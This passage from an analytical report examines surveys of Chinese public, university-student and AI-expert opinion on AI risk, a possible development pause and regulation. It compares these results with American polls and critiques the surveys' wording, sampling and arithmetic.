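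Neither observation shows that trust causes optimism, since general satisfaction with how the country is doing could cause both. Brauner and colleagues cite several studies in which people who trusted their government more also viewed AI more favourably. They suggest that trust could explain why their Chinese participants valued AI more than perceived risks and benefits alone would predict, but they did not measure trust.

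People have some reason to expect the state to act. According to ChinaTalk, state media at first compared opponents of driverless cars to the Luddites, then softened their tone as drivers' frustration persisted. An arbitration panel in Beijing and a court in Hangzhou have since rejected the argument that an employer may dismiss someone merely because AI does the job more cheaply. But confidence in the state hasn't removed worry about jobs.

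Trust in the state can lower a person's worry without changing her view of the technology. Roughly, her estimate of the danger is

chance of harm = (chance that a dangerous situation arises) × (chance that the government fails to contain it)

Suppose a woman in Wuhan thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI systems will try to escape human control, but expects the government to stop 95 percent of such attempts. She would put the chance of harm at 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. A man in Ohio who thinks there is only a 1 percent chance of an attempt, but expects his government to do nothing to stop it, would also arrive at 1 percent. Both might tell a pollster that they are not very worried. But she considers an attempt 20 times as likely as he does, so she would have good reason to object if her government relaxed its controls.

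A pollster could distinguish the belief that AI poses little danger from trust in the government to manage it by asking how dangerous AI would be if the government did nothing. The Tsinghua question asks respondents to rate the threat *to China*, so their answers probably already account for what China would do about it.

### Daily use and visible benefits

Chinese companies have put AI into products people use every day, and most of the leading Chinese models are free. The Star quotes Bai Guo, a professor at a Shanghai business school, who says people feel positive about AI because they find it useful. According to the article, dangers such as unemployment still feel remote to them.

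Using AI products plausibly explains why people like them, but it explains less well why people would be unafraid of AI. If use reduced fear, the heaviest users should worry least. S&P Global found that most consumers in the Asia-Pacific region use generative AI, compared with just under half of Americans. But it also found that Chinese respondents were about as likely as Americans to think AI might replace their jobs, and that South Koreans and Indians were more likely to think so.

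Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) also provides evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI reduces worry. In around half of the 37 countries surveyed, people who had heard or read a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. However, hearing about AI is different from using it, and people who know little about AI are more likely to say they are unsure. The link between use and optimism may also exist partly because people who already like AI are more willing to try it.

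### Decades of growth alongside new technology

Many Chinese adults have seen incomes rise and daily life improve as new technology arrived. The technology writer Afra Wang, quoted in The Star, describes a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on her phone while delivery drones fly over her apartment. Someone with that experience might reasonably expect the next technology to be good too.

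Pew found more worry about jobs in countries with a higher GDP per person. This seems to fit the explanation, but GDP per person measures how rich a country is now, while the explanation depends on how fast people's lives have improved.

South Korea is a better test. It went from poverty to wealth within living memory, in large part through electronics, so South Koreans should be hopeful too. Yet Pew Research Center lists it with Australia and the United States among the countries where around seven in ten adults or more expect AI to cause job losses over the next twenty years. Perhaps the effect fades once growth slows, in which case Chinese optimism should fade as well. Either way, past rapid growth is not enough to keep people from worrying about AI.

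Optimism about AI may also be part of a broader confidence. In the Tsinghua survey, about half of respondents thought the world was generally safe, and only 18 percent thought it unsafe. More than 70 percent had a positive view of China's own security. People this confident about war and economic crises would probably be fairly confident about AI too, whatever their experience of technology.

### Little exposure to arguments about extinction

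People might also be calm because they have rarely heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The Star reports that censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and China permits no independent labour unions, which are among the loudest critics of AI in the West. In a 2019 study of Chinese media users by Di Cui and Fang Wu, cited by Brauner and colleagues, media use was linked to seeing more benefits in AI but not to seeing more or less risk. State control of the media could explain this result.

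However, the idea of uncontrollable AI is familiar in China. Xi Jinping has warned that AI must not "spiral out of control". Only about 4 percent of the Tsinghua respondents said they were unsure how threatening uncontrolled AI was, a smaller share than for nuclear war. But respondents may recognise the idea without having heard a detailed argument for it, and they may have been picturing a film plot when they answered.

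An experiment could show how much exposure to arguments about AI extinction risk affects concern. The Center for International Security and Strategy has already run a similar experiment on attitudes toward the United States. It first gave some respondents news reports about trade with a positive, negative or neutral tone. Those who read nothing rated the United States 40.67 out of 100 on average, compared with 48.05 for those who read the positive reports and 35.27 for those who read the negative ones. If the centre instead gave respondents a serious case for AI extinction risk, a large rise in concern would suggest that people had been calm partly because they hadn't heard it. If concern barely changed, lack of exposure would be a poor explanation for their calm.

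### Enthusiasm as fear of being left behind

Writing in Asterisk, Zilan Qian accepts that some Chinese enthusiasm for AI is real but thinks much of it may be fear. She starts with the economic reforms of the 1990s. As the government exposed state-owned companies to market competition, more than 24 million people lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. Many lived in the industrial northeast, where an employer often provided housing, medical care and schooling as well as wages. In the same decade, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south, grew almost eightfold.

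Some people got rich while others lost everything, and many concluded that those left behind had been lazy or unskilled. Officials described the changes as inevitable, so adapting seemed the only choice. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join every new trend because they fear there won't be another. Qian gives learning English and learning to code as earlier examples. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent. They queued despite official warnings about its security risks, which suggests that people do not always leave safety to the state.

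On this reading, a respondent who agrees that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may mean that the country needs it and that she can't do without it. Qian points out that people could also describe the layoffs as good for the nation on balance. She also cites figures showing that 95 percent are willing to accept AI and 49 percent believe it will replace jobs. If both figures come from the same sample, at least 44 percent of respondents hold both views.

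She is right that the usual questions don't distinguish fear from enthusiasm, but that means they don't particularly support her own explanation either. Indonesians are about as excited about AI products as Chinese respondents are, and they didn't live through China's layoffs. Most Chinese people in their twenties didn't live through them either, and would have had to learn the lesson from parents, teachers and a harsh job market.

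A pollster could test Qian's explanation against plain optimism by asking respondents whether they would be better or worse off if they alone stopped using AI, and then if everyone stopped. People who simply like AI would expect to be worse off in both cases, while people who use it for fear of falling behind would expect to be worse off if they stopped alone but might be relieved if everyone did. If many respondents answered like the second group, that would strongly support Qian's explanation.

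No Chinese survey appears to have asked these questions. The closest result is Edelman's finding that most Chinese respondents who trusted AI also felt it was being forced on them, which fits Qian's account well unless they were simply agreeing with the statement. Tencent's researchers could partly test the account with the kind of data they already collect, by comparing work anxiety among frequent and occasional AI users. If fear drives adoption, frequent users should be at least as anxious as occasional ones. Tencent's finding that younger people are more anxious slightly supports this, provided that younger people also use AI more.

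## The 2024 survey of students at Peking and Tsinghua universities

In April 2024 Nick Corvino and Boshen Li asked students at China's two most prestigious universities about human extinction and a pause in AI development, two topics that most pollsters leave out. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, published the results as *Survey*. Most of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, as Chinese respondents usually do, but more than a third wanted a worldwide pause, and a large majority wanted the government to regulate AI.

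### How Corvino and Li ran it

Between 18 and 20 April, the researchers collected 1,028 valid responses, 518 from Peking University and 510 from Tsinghua. They recruited on the universities' "Treehole" forums, which only current students can enter, and paid each participant a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. They asked students to name their university, checked IP addresses and excluded responses from elsewhere.

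About 60 percent of respondents were men. Neither university publishes its sex ratio, but Corvino and Li estimated from departmental announcements and similar sources that it is also about 60 to 40, so they did not weight the answers. Students who answer questionnaires on a campus forum may differ from other students in other ways nobody has measured, so this is a convenience sample even of the two universities.

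Li was studying philosophy at Peking University and had interned at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Boshen Li*. If his interests influenced the questionnaire, they more likely raised the reported concern than lowered it.

The survey was conducted in spring 2024, the month before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and students may think differently now. A later student questionnaire, run with the social app Soul, covered habits rather than risk. According to *遇事不决问AI* (2025) ("When in doubt, ask AI"), 99.2 percent of the university students who responded used AI, and about two-thirds turned to it first when they had a problem.

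### The American polls it borrowed from

Corvino and Li took most of their questions from American polls. Their main model was *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a survey of 2,444 adults conducted for the think tank Rethink Priorities on 14 April 2023. They also used a YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens from the same month and a Monmouth University (2023) poll, for which interviewers telephoned 805 adults in January 2023. On regulation, they cited a Harris poll of 2,050 adults published by the research organisation MITRE (2023). Only the Monmouth poll used a probability sample. The table gives percentages.

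| Topic | Students, April 2024 | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 35 for, 43 against | 51 for, 25 against (Elsey and Moss); 57 for, 22 against (YouGov, shortest wording) |
| More good than harm | 80 agree, 7 disagree | 48 more good, 31 more harm (Elsey and Moss); 9 more good, 41 more harm (Monmouth University) |
| Daily worry | 31 worried, 49 not | 28 worried, 72 not (Elsey and Moss) |
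| Government regulation | 85 for, 6 against | 82 for (MITRE); 70 for, 21 against (Elsey and Moss); 55 for, 41 against (Monmouth University) |
| AI becoming more intelligent than humans | 50 agree, 33 disagree | 67 at least moderately likely (Elsey and Moss) |
| AI as a threat to human existence | 17 agree, 64 disagree | 55 worried (Monmouth University); 44 likely (YouGov); 22 likely within 50 years (Elsey and Moss) |

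### A clear gap on the pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter (the pause letter) calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Opponents of a pause outnumbered supporters by 8 percentage points among the students, while supporters outnumbered opponents among Americans by 26 points in Elsey and Moss's survey and by 35 to 42 points in YouGov's.

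Wording probably explains little of this. YouGov randomly gave each respondent a bare question, one that quoted the letter's warning, or one that also included the critics' reply, and support stayed between 57 and 61 percent across the three versions. The students' question resembled the bare version, although a worldwide pause on "large-scale" systems may sound more drastic than one on "some kinds of AI development".

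The high share of men in the student sample explains little either. Elsey and Moss found that opposition was about one and a half times as common among men as among women. If 60 percent of their sample had been men, opposition would have risen only from 25 to about 26 percent. Older Americans were the most supportive of a pause, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every group Elsey and Moss examined.

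Timing may explain part of the gap, since a year had passed and the letter was no longer in the news. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until 2024, puts American support at 69 percent just after the letter, 58 percent about a week later and 56 percent that June. The early drop partly reflects changes in the questions. Support would have had to fall much further over the following ten months to reach the students' 35 percent.

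The students' general optimism is a more likely explanation. Americans who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, and far more of the students had that expectation. But 80 percent of the students expected more good than harm and 35 percent wanted a pause, so at least 15 percent held both views. That is at least two-fifths of those who wanted a pause.

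The level of support is more relevant than the gap to the claim that people in China dismiss AI risk. More than a third of these students backed a precaution that would require sacrifices, a somewhat larger share than the 27 percent who supported a similar pause in CLAI's 2023 survey. Some opponents may also take the danger seriously but doubt that American companies would honour a pause.

### Little or no gap on regulation and daily worry

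The students' 85.3 percent support for regulation is close to MITRE's 82 percent, and level with the 85 percent that Digital Trends reports for the next round of the same poll. Other American polls show less support, but their questions were about a federal agency modelled on the one that approves medicines. Corvino and Li named no agency, so MITRE's figure is the better comparison. It may be slightly flattering to regulation, because the MITRE statement mentioned consumer protection. (The web summary of the students' results misprints 85.31 and 60.7 percent as 31 and 7. Hope, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChinaBrief, Volume 24, Issue 16*, the PDF edition, have the correct figures.)

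Corvino and Li consider the students distinctive for combining optimism about AI with a wish for regulation, because optimists elsewhere usually want less regulation. Elsey and Moss did find that optimistic Americans wanted less. But MITRE surveyed 200 American technology experts, who trusted AI more than the public did and were also keener on regulating it. Two-thirds of the experts thought today's AI was safe and secure, compared with 48 percent of the public, and 91 percent wanted regulation. Educated people who follow technology may commonly hold both views, whatever their country.

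Similar shares of the students and of Americans worried about AI day to day: 31 percent of the students, 28 percent of Americans in April 2023 and 32 percent when Rethink Priorities repeated the question that June. The students look much more anxious if we compare the shares who worried little or not at all, which were 49 percent of the students and 72 percent of Americans in April. That comparison is less fair because 20 percent of the students gave a neutral or uncertain answer, while the American scale, which ran from "not at all" to "nearly all the time", had no neutral option. The questions may not match exactly, since the American one specified "negative" effects and the printed English version of the students' question does not include that word.

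The students were roughly as worried about AI as Americans were, but they were 32 percentage points more likely to expect it to do more good than harm. The size of that gap depends on which American poll is used. Monmouth described AI as computers that think for themselves and offered "about equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer. Only 9 percent of its respondents expected more good than harm, 39 points fewer than in the other American poll.

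### Doubts about safety without cooperation

Corvino and Li also asked students whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 60.7 percent disagreed while 25.7 percent agreed. This result is unusually informative because students had to disagree to express concern, so any tendency to agree with survey statements would have lowered the 60.7 percent. At least 41 percent of the students must have both expected AI to do more good than harm and doubted that it would be developed safely without cooperation.

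A student who thought AI would be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed, so the figure doesn't necessarily measure faith in diplomacy. It also doesn't show which dangers the students had in mind.

The survey has no close American counterpart on whether AI can be safe without cooperation. *Survey* cites two American polls, but both concern particular policies. In one, 59 percent of voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare. In the other, 71 percent of adults disapproved of the chip company Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China.

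### Why the extinction answers are hard to compare

In the survey, 17.3 percent of students agreed that AI could threaten human existence, 63.7 percent disagreed, and 19 percent were neutral or unsure. These answers are the most direct evidence on whether students dismiss the risk, but also the hardest to interpret. Corvino and Li compared them with YouGov's finding that 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction.

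It isn't clear what the students were disagreeing with. In the printed question, students had to say how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that AI could pose such a threat. A student who accepted the possibility without worrying about it would count as unconcerned only under the first reading. If nearly two-thirds denied that AI could threaten humanity, that would be substantial evidence of dismissal, but the evidence would be much weaker if they only meant that they weren't worried.

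The printed wording also differs from YouGov's likelihood question and almost matches a Monmouth University question, to which 55 percent of Americans answered that they were at least somewhat worried. Elsey and Moss had already criticised a similar YouGov question about "concern", because respondents could take it to mean how likely extinction was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt. They asked about likelihood separately and, unlike Corvino and Li, set time limits. They found that 9 percent of Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty.

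The American figures range from 9 to 55 percent depending on the question, and the students' 17 percent falls within that range. Adjusting for age doesn't make the comparison clearer, because younger Americans were more concerned than older ones in YouGov's poll (60 percent of those under 30 and 30 percent of those 65 and over) but less worried in Monmouth's.

There is probably still a real gap, because even if every neutral or unsure student had agreed, the total would have been 36 percent, below the 43 to 55 percent in the American polls without a time limit. American concern also had not faded much by the time of the student survey. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 43 percent were still concerned in November 2023.

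But the gap may have more to do with elite universities than with China. The Harvard undergraduates mentioned earlier were also much less likely than American voters to call extinction risk from AI a global priority. If students at top universities are generally more sceptical than the public, comparing Tsinghua students with the American public exaggerates the national difference. Asking students at Harvard and Tsinghua the same question in the same month would be a much better test.

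Doubts about AI's abilities only partly explain the students' lack of concern. Half of them expected AI to become more intelligent than humans, so at least about a third must have expected this without agreeing that AI could threaten humanity. Tsinghua students reported more familiarity with AI than Peking University students and were less likely to expect it to surpass human intelligence.

### Last among extinction causes, near the top among AI risks

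Corvino and Li also asked the students to rank possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. AI also came last among the five named threats when Elsey and Moss asked Americans for the single most likely cause, with 4 percent choosing it and 42 percent choosing nuclear war.

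AI's last place in the ranking depends partly on which other causes were listed. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes, AI ranked fifth for concern, ahead of asteroid impact, worldwide infertility and alien invasion. A ranking also doesn't show how likely students thought each cause was. A student who gave nuclear war a 20 percent chance of ending humanity and AI a 5 percent chance could rank AI last and still take its risk seriously.

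When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk placed much higher. It got the second most first-place votes, after surveillance or loss of privacy, which got 26.6 percent. When Corvino and Li also counted lower preferences, existential risk came third, behind misinformation.

These two rankings are compatible because they compare different things. In the first, students compared AI with other threats, such as nuclear weapons. In the second, they compared extinction with other harms from AI, such as biased software. A student can think both that AI is the least likely of five things to kill everyone and that killing everyone is the worst thing AI might do. The wording also differs, since students asked what is "most concerning" may consider how bad an outcome would be, while "most likely" refers only to its probability.

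*Survey* does not give the share of students who put existential risk first, but its second-place ranking limits what that share could be. If the list contained only the seven risks that Corvino and Li name, the share was between about 12 percent, the average for the six risks below surveillance, and surveillance's 26.6 percent. The 17 percent who agreed that AI could threaten humanity is within that range, so the same minority may account for both results. That would also fit the drop to third place when lower preferences were counted, since a risk that a minority puts first and many others rank low tends to lose ground under such a count.

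### Elite students as future officials and researchers

Corvino and Li point out that many graduates of these universities will have influential careers, but they warn against extending the results to the wider population. Inferring the views of China's future leaders from the survey is also risky, because most of the students will become neither senior officials nor AI researchers, and those who do may not be typical of their classmates.

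The survey is weak evidence about the views of future senior officials, because students take decades to reach those posts. A 21-year-old respondent who enters government will be 45 in 2048, after two decades in institutions that choose whom to promote and teach them what to say. Today's senior officials will make many of the important decisions about AI before then. The survey is better evidence about the assumptions that young officials bring to their first jobs.

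The link to researchers is closer, since a doctoral student could join an AI company within a year or two. But the published results don't separate students of AI from students of law or history. If one in twenty respondents planned to work in AI, there would be about 51 of them, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The only hint of how their views might differ is that students at Tsinghua, the more technical university, were more sceptical that AI would surpass humans. Future engineers may therefore be less worried than the whole sample suggests, but differences in subject or in who visits each university's forum could also produce that result.

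### What payment through WeChat does to anonymity

Corvino and Li describe the responses as anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid. WeChat accounts are normally tied to a phone number, and phone numbers in China are registered under real names. "Confidential" would be more accurate, because students had to trust the researchers not to connect their names with their answers. A cautious student might have refused to take part or given safe answers.

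Pressure on respondents matters most for the questions about regulation by the Chinese government and cooperation with the United States, where *Survey* notes that the majority answers match official preferences. Pressure may have inflated both figures, but it isn't needed to explain the support for regulation, since Americans, who had no comparable reason for caution, supported regulation almost as strongly.

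For the questions about extinction and the pause, it is harder to say which answer would have felt safe. The Chinese government both promotes AI and warns about losing control of it, so a nervous student could have found official support for either view. More than a quarter of students chose surveillance as the top AI risk, making it the most popular answer. Surveillance is a fairly sensitive subject in China and the students had given their WeChat IDs, which suggests that many weren't especially guarded, although some may have been thinking of surveillance by companies rather than the state.

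Elsey and Moss used a simple method to check whether people were being candid, and it would also work on a Chinese campus. They asked Americans for their own views on extinction, then asked what share of the population thought it at least moderately likely within ten years. The theory is that people who hide an unpopular opinion will still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18 percent, twice the 9 percent who gave that answer for themselves, though Elsey and Moss caution that people may overestimate how worried others are. If Chinese students guessed that far more than 17 percent of their classmates thought AI could threaten humanity, that would suggest, but not prove, that some had understated their own concern.

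## Surveys of Chinese AI scholars and developers

CLAI surveyed AI scholars and developers in China, along with people in other fields, in 2021 and 2023. In 2021 about two-thirds of respondents said that strong AI poses an existential risk, and about three-quarters said that it should be developed. In 2023 a third supported some form of pause. These results are dated, since the 2021 survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT and the 2023 one closed three weeks after the release of GPT-4, but no newer survey appears to have replaced them.

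### How CLAI ran the 2021 survey

In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun describe a 13-question online survey that ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Their team posted it publicly and shared it on WeChat, both in chat groups and on the feed where users share posts with their contacts. The team received 1,049 responses and discarded 17 as invalid, leaving 1,032. Respondents were anonymous and could skip any question.

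About 14 percent of respondents were AI scholars and 15 percent worked in AI research and development, together making up 28.9 percent of the sample, or 298 people. Another 27 percent worked in other natural sciences, 5 percent were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38 percent had other professions. Seven in ten respondents therefore worked outside AI, although the foreword describes the sample as mainly students and scholars in AI-related fields. The headline percentages can't be taken as the opinion of Chinese AI researchers.

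The sample also included 63 people with academic honours, such as fellows of the China Computer Federation and scholars of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. BAAI and three professional societies invited them to take part.

Zeng and Sun defined strong AI as covering both artificial general intelligence, which can do every task a human can, and superintelligence, which surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence. They defined six terms in all, but not "existential risk".

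### Dangerous but worth developing

The table gives the percentage who answered yes to each question.

| Question | All respondents | Honoured experts |
|---|---|---|
| Can strong AI be achieved? | – | 80.6 |
| Should strong AI be developed? | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Does strong AI pose an existential risk to humans? | 68.4 | 72.1 |
| Are humans willing to coexist harmoniously with it? | About 69 | 75.8 |
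| Can it coexist harmoniously with humans? | About 69 | 69.4 |

At least 45.5 percent of respondents must have said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it should be developed, assuming that nearly everyone answered both questions. This is because 68.4 percent saw an existential risk, while only 22.9 percent did not say that strong AI should be developed. About two-thirds or more of those who saw the risk therefore still favoured development.

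These respondents could favour developing strong AI and also fear it without contradiction. Honoured experts who favoured development expected strong AI to raise productivity, help prevent natural disasters and improve humanity's chances of survival. They also gave reasons for fearing it, including competition with humans for resources and people's inability to restrain its behaviour.

Chinese AI researchers made a similar case that year in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), warning that humanity might face major security risks once such AI exists. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine consciousness that humans can't control. They wanted strict limits on the values built into such systems, but also wanted China to train more researchers in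 strong AI. Co-author Tiejun Huang, who headed BAAI at the time, helped Zeng and Sun reach the professional societies.

Zeng and Sun asked an open question about the risks of strong AI, and respondents most often wrote about uncontrollability. Some feared that AI would take power from humans or destroy them. Unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor were also common worries. Zeng and Sun give no counts, so the size of uncontrollability's lead is unknown. Because respondents described this worry in their own words, their answers are better evidence of real concern about loss of control than a yes to a ready-made question would be.

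An open question about benefits drew more hopeful answers. About 73 percent of respondents named benefits, 23 percent left the space blank, and 4 percent wrote that there were none, that the benefits were unclear or that the harms were greater. Few respondents therefore rejected strong AI outright, though more than two-thirds had called it an existential risk.

### AI professionals and honoured experts

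AI professionals were less convinced of the existential risk than other respondents. Zeng and Sun show this breakdown in a chart, and their text gives no percentage for AI professionals. The overall figure of 68.4 percent doesn't show whether most of them saw a risk. If exactly half of them had said yes, 76 percent of everyone else would have had to say yes to produce that average, which is quite possible.

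The honoured experts seem to point the other way, since 72.1 percent of them saw an existential risk, slightly more than in the whole sample. But there were few of them. The published percentages fit 44 yes answers out of 61 on existential risk and 49 out of 62 on development, which suggests that one or two people skipped each question. For the risk question the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.721 × 0.279 / 61) ≈ 0.11

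or about 11 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 61 to 83 percent. For development the margin is about 10 points. The honoured experts were 4 points above the whole sample on risk and 2 points above it on development, so neither difference means anything. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the majority itself, because even the bottom of the range is well above half.

That calculation assumes a random sample, but these experts chose whether to answer. According to the foreword, 63 experts were invited, the same number who took part, so that figure probably counts only those who accepted. Suppose the societies had approached 300 people, and only a third of those who ignored the invitation thought strong AI an existential risk. The share among all 300 would then be about 41 percent. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but self-selection could make a minority view look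 like that of a large majority, and the margin of error doesn't account for this.

At least 30 of the 63 must have both seen an existential risk and favoured development. Holding both views was therefore common even among senior specialists, so it was not simply a result of surveying people who knew little about AI.

Few of these specialists thought strong AI was close. Zeng and Sun asked them for the highest level of animal intelligence that autonomous AI, meaning AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment, would reach by 2030. Thirteen chose the fruit fly and ten the rat, while seventeen thought there would be no autonomous AI by then. Only three expected it to reach the human level, so at least 41 of the 44 experts who saw an existential risk did not expect human-level autonomous AI within nine years.

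Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen on development, at 63.6 percent. Zeng and Sun conclude that they are more concerned about ethics and safety. This is plausible but needs a bigger sample, because there were only about 55 of these scholars and the gap of about 14 points from everyone else is just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

### The date when strong AI would arrive

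In their key findings from the 2021 survey, Zeng and Sun write that around 90 percent of participants believed "after 2120" would be "even more promising" for achieving strong AI. This is easy to misread as meaning that nine in ten respondents expected strong AI only after 2120, which would put the existential risk they saw at least a century away.

The detailed analysis, however, shows that Zeng and Sun got 89.08 percent by adding up the shares for every date respondents could choose, including the last option, "after 2120". The most popular choice was 2050, followed by "after 2120". The figure therefore means that about nine in ten expected strong AI to arrive eventually, and most of the others presumably thought it never would.

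For AI scholars and developers, the cumulative share was slightly lower, at 87.88 percent. People in AI and other sciences were more likely than humanities scholars and people in other professions to say that strong AI would never arrive. This may partly explain why AI professionals were less convinced of the existential risk, since strong AI can't endanger anyone if it is never built.

Even the share who expected strong AI eventually may be somewhat too high. Over 76 percent of the AI professionals said it can be achieved, but nearly 88 percent chose a date for it. Some who doubted it was possible may have chosen "after 2120" to mean "never", though skipped questions could also explain part of the difference.

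Zeng and Sun compare the 89 percent with an earlier international survey by Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher. By their account, 90 percent of AI scholars in that survey expected such AI by around 2109. They take this as partial evidence that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later. But the 89 percent includes people who answered "after 2120", which has no end date. A fair comparison would use only the people who chose a date up to about 2109.

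### What a yes to existential risk means

The question about existential risk didn't ask how likely or severe the risk was. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and another who put it at 60 percent could both say that strong AI "poses" the risk. The question also didn't define "existential risk", so a third could say yes while thinking of mass unemployment or the end of human supremacy. The 68.4 percent is good evidence that most respondents thought the danger was possible, but it doesn't show how large they thought it was.

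The question also left out how soon the danger might arrive and how much anyone should do about it. A November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, considered such factors separately. It rated loss of control over general AI as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and made it a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. An analyst who agreed with that assessment could still have answered yes in Zeng and Sun's survey.

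Concern can appear much lower when the question is different. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers around the world to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and only 3 percent named existential risk. A researcher could say yes to CLAI's question and still answer "misinformation" to this one. The two results therefore give a low estimate of serious worry (3 percent) and a high one (68 percent), at least for people who interpret the questions in the usual way.

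As in the Edelman poll, a habit of agreeing may have inflated the results. For each question in the table with a whole-sample figure, about 68 to 77 percent said yes, whether the statement was alarming or reassuring. At least 37 percent must have said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can coexist harmoniously with humans. These answers are compatible, because a risk need not come true. But CLAI could have measured how many people tend to say yes by asking half the sample whether strong AI is *safe* for humanity.

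### The April 2023 survey on a pause

CLAI ran its next survey with the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that Zeng also directs. This time respondents said whether they supported the pause letter, whereas the 2021 questions concerned a hypothetical machine. The centre's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the results. By 4 April 2023, 566 people across most Chinese provinces had answered the anonymous online questionnaire. The centre dates the letter to 29 March, six days earlier, but the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March.

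Respondents split into three groups of similar size:

- 27.4 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.7 percent wanted a six-month pause in research on all large AI models.
- 30.6 percent did not support a pause.
- 29.5 percent did not believe that a pause would be effective.

These shares add up to 93.1 percent, and the other 6.9 percent, about 39 people, is unexplained in the published text. Supporters of some pause outnumbered opponents by about 187 people (33.0 percent) to 173 (30.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

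Doubting that a pause would work is different from thinking it unnecessary. Some respondents called a pause unrealistic, and one dismissed the letter as a show. If the centre had offered only "support" and "oppose", support could have been anywhere from 33 to 63 percent, depending on how the doubters answered. American pollsters generally didn't offer an option for people who doubted a pause would work, so the low Chinese support partly reflects the questionnaire. The Chinese student survey of 2024 found 35 percent in favour of a six-month pause on large-scale AI systems, close to the 33 percent here.

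Supporters of a pause worried that nobody could see inside models like GPT-4, that regulators had no effective way to oversee them, and that AI might escape control, enslave humans or threaten their existence. Opponents argued that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and that China could develop and govern AI at the same time. A few thought that large models were overrated, so worrying about them was pointless. Only this last reason for opposing a pause amounts to dismissing the danger, and the centre doesn't say how many people gave it.

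More than half of the respondents who wanted a pause also expected large models to have a positive effect on society. About 86 percent of all respondents expected a positive effect, so at least 19 percent of the sample must have held both views.

### People who work on large models

Respondents working on large models had the most to lose from a pause, and 45.7 percent of them opposed it. One sentence in the published analysis suggests that they made up 45.7 percent of all opponents, but a later sentence states the figure correctly, and the arithmetic supports this reading. There were about 173 opponents, and no whole number of people is 45.71 percent of 173, but 32 out of 70 is 45.71 percent.

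A group of 70 also fits the 81.4 percent of practitioners who wanted mandatory safety frameworks. If there were 70, the margin of error for the 45.7 percent who opposed a pause is about 12 points. About 28 percent of everyone else opposed a pause, and a gap that large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Support for a pause, including a pause on all large models, was only slightly lower among practitioners (above 27 percent) than in the whole sample (33 percent). That leaves at most 27 percent of practitioners who doubted that a pause would work or gave no reported answer, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. People who build large models seem to have been more willing to oppose a pause outright, perhaps because they had stronger opinions on the subject, or because they thought a pause would work and did not want to stop.

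Of all respondents, 90.8 percent said that an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. The share was 93.2 percent among AI and machine learning professionals who did not work on large models, and 82.7 percent among opponents of a pause. At least 27 percent of the large-model practitioners must have both opposed a pause and supported mandatory frameworks. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance infers that most practitioners see such frameworks as the way to solve the problem.

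That inference is reasonable, but the question didn't mention any drawbacks. A framework could be anything from a form that a company fills in once a year to an inspector who can stop a launch, and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose ethics and safety. The third of respondents who wanted a pause are better evidence of concern about severe dangers, because a pause would have obvious drawbacks.

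The centre charts its breakdown by field, and the few subgroup figures in its text can mislead. It reports that 100 percent of respondents in psychology and cognitive science supported mandatory frameworks, and that 23.52 percent of them expected large models to affect society badly. The second figure fits 4 people out of 17, so "100 percent" may mean 17 people. The centre also makes at least one mistake in the text, where it attributes an opinion about competition between nations to 0.15 percent of participants, which is less than one person in a sample of 566.

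### Recruitment and the sponsor's concerns

CLAI used convenience samples in both surveys. The 2021 questionnaire spread through WeChat contacts, so people outside those circles were less likely to see it. The published account of the 2023 survey doesn't say how the researchers found respondents, but 92 percent already knew about large AI models and 85 percent had at least tried a product based on them. Both samples probably underrepresent engineers at companies far from Beijing who have no interest in AI ethics.

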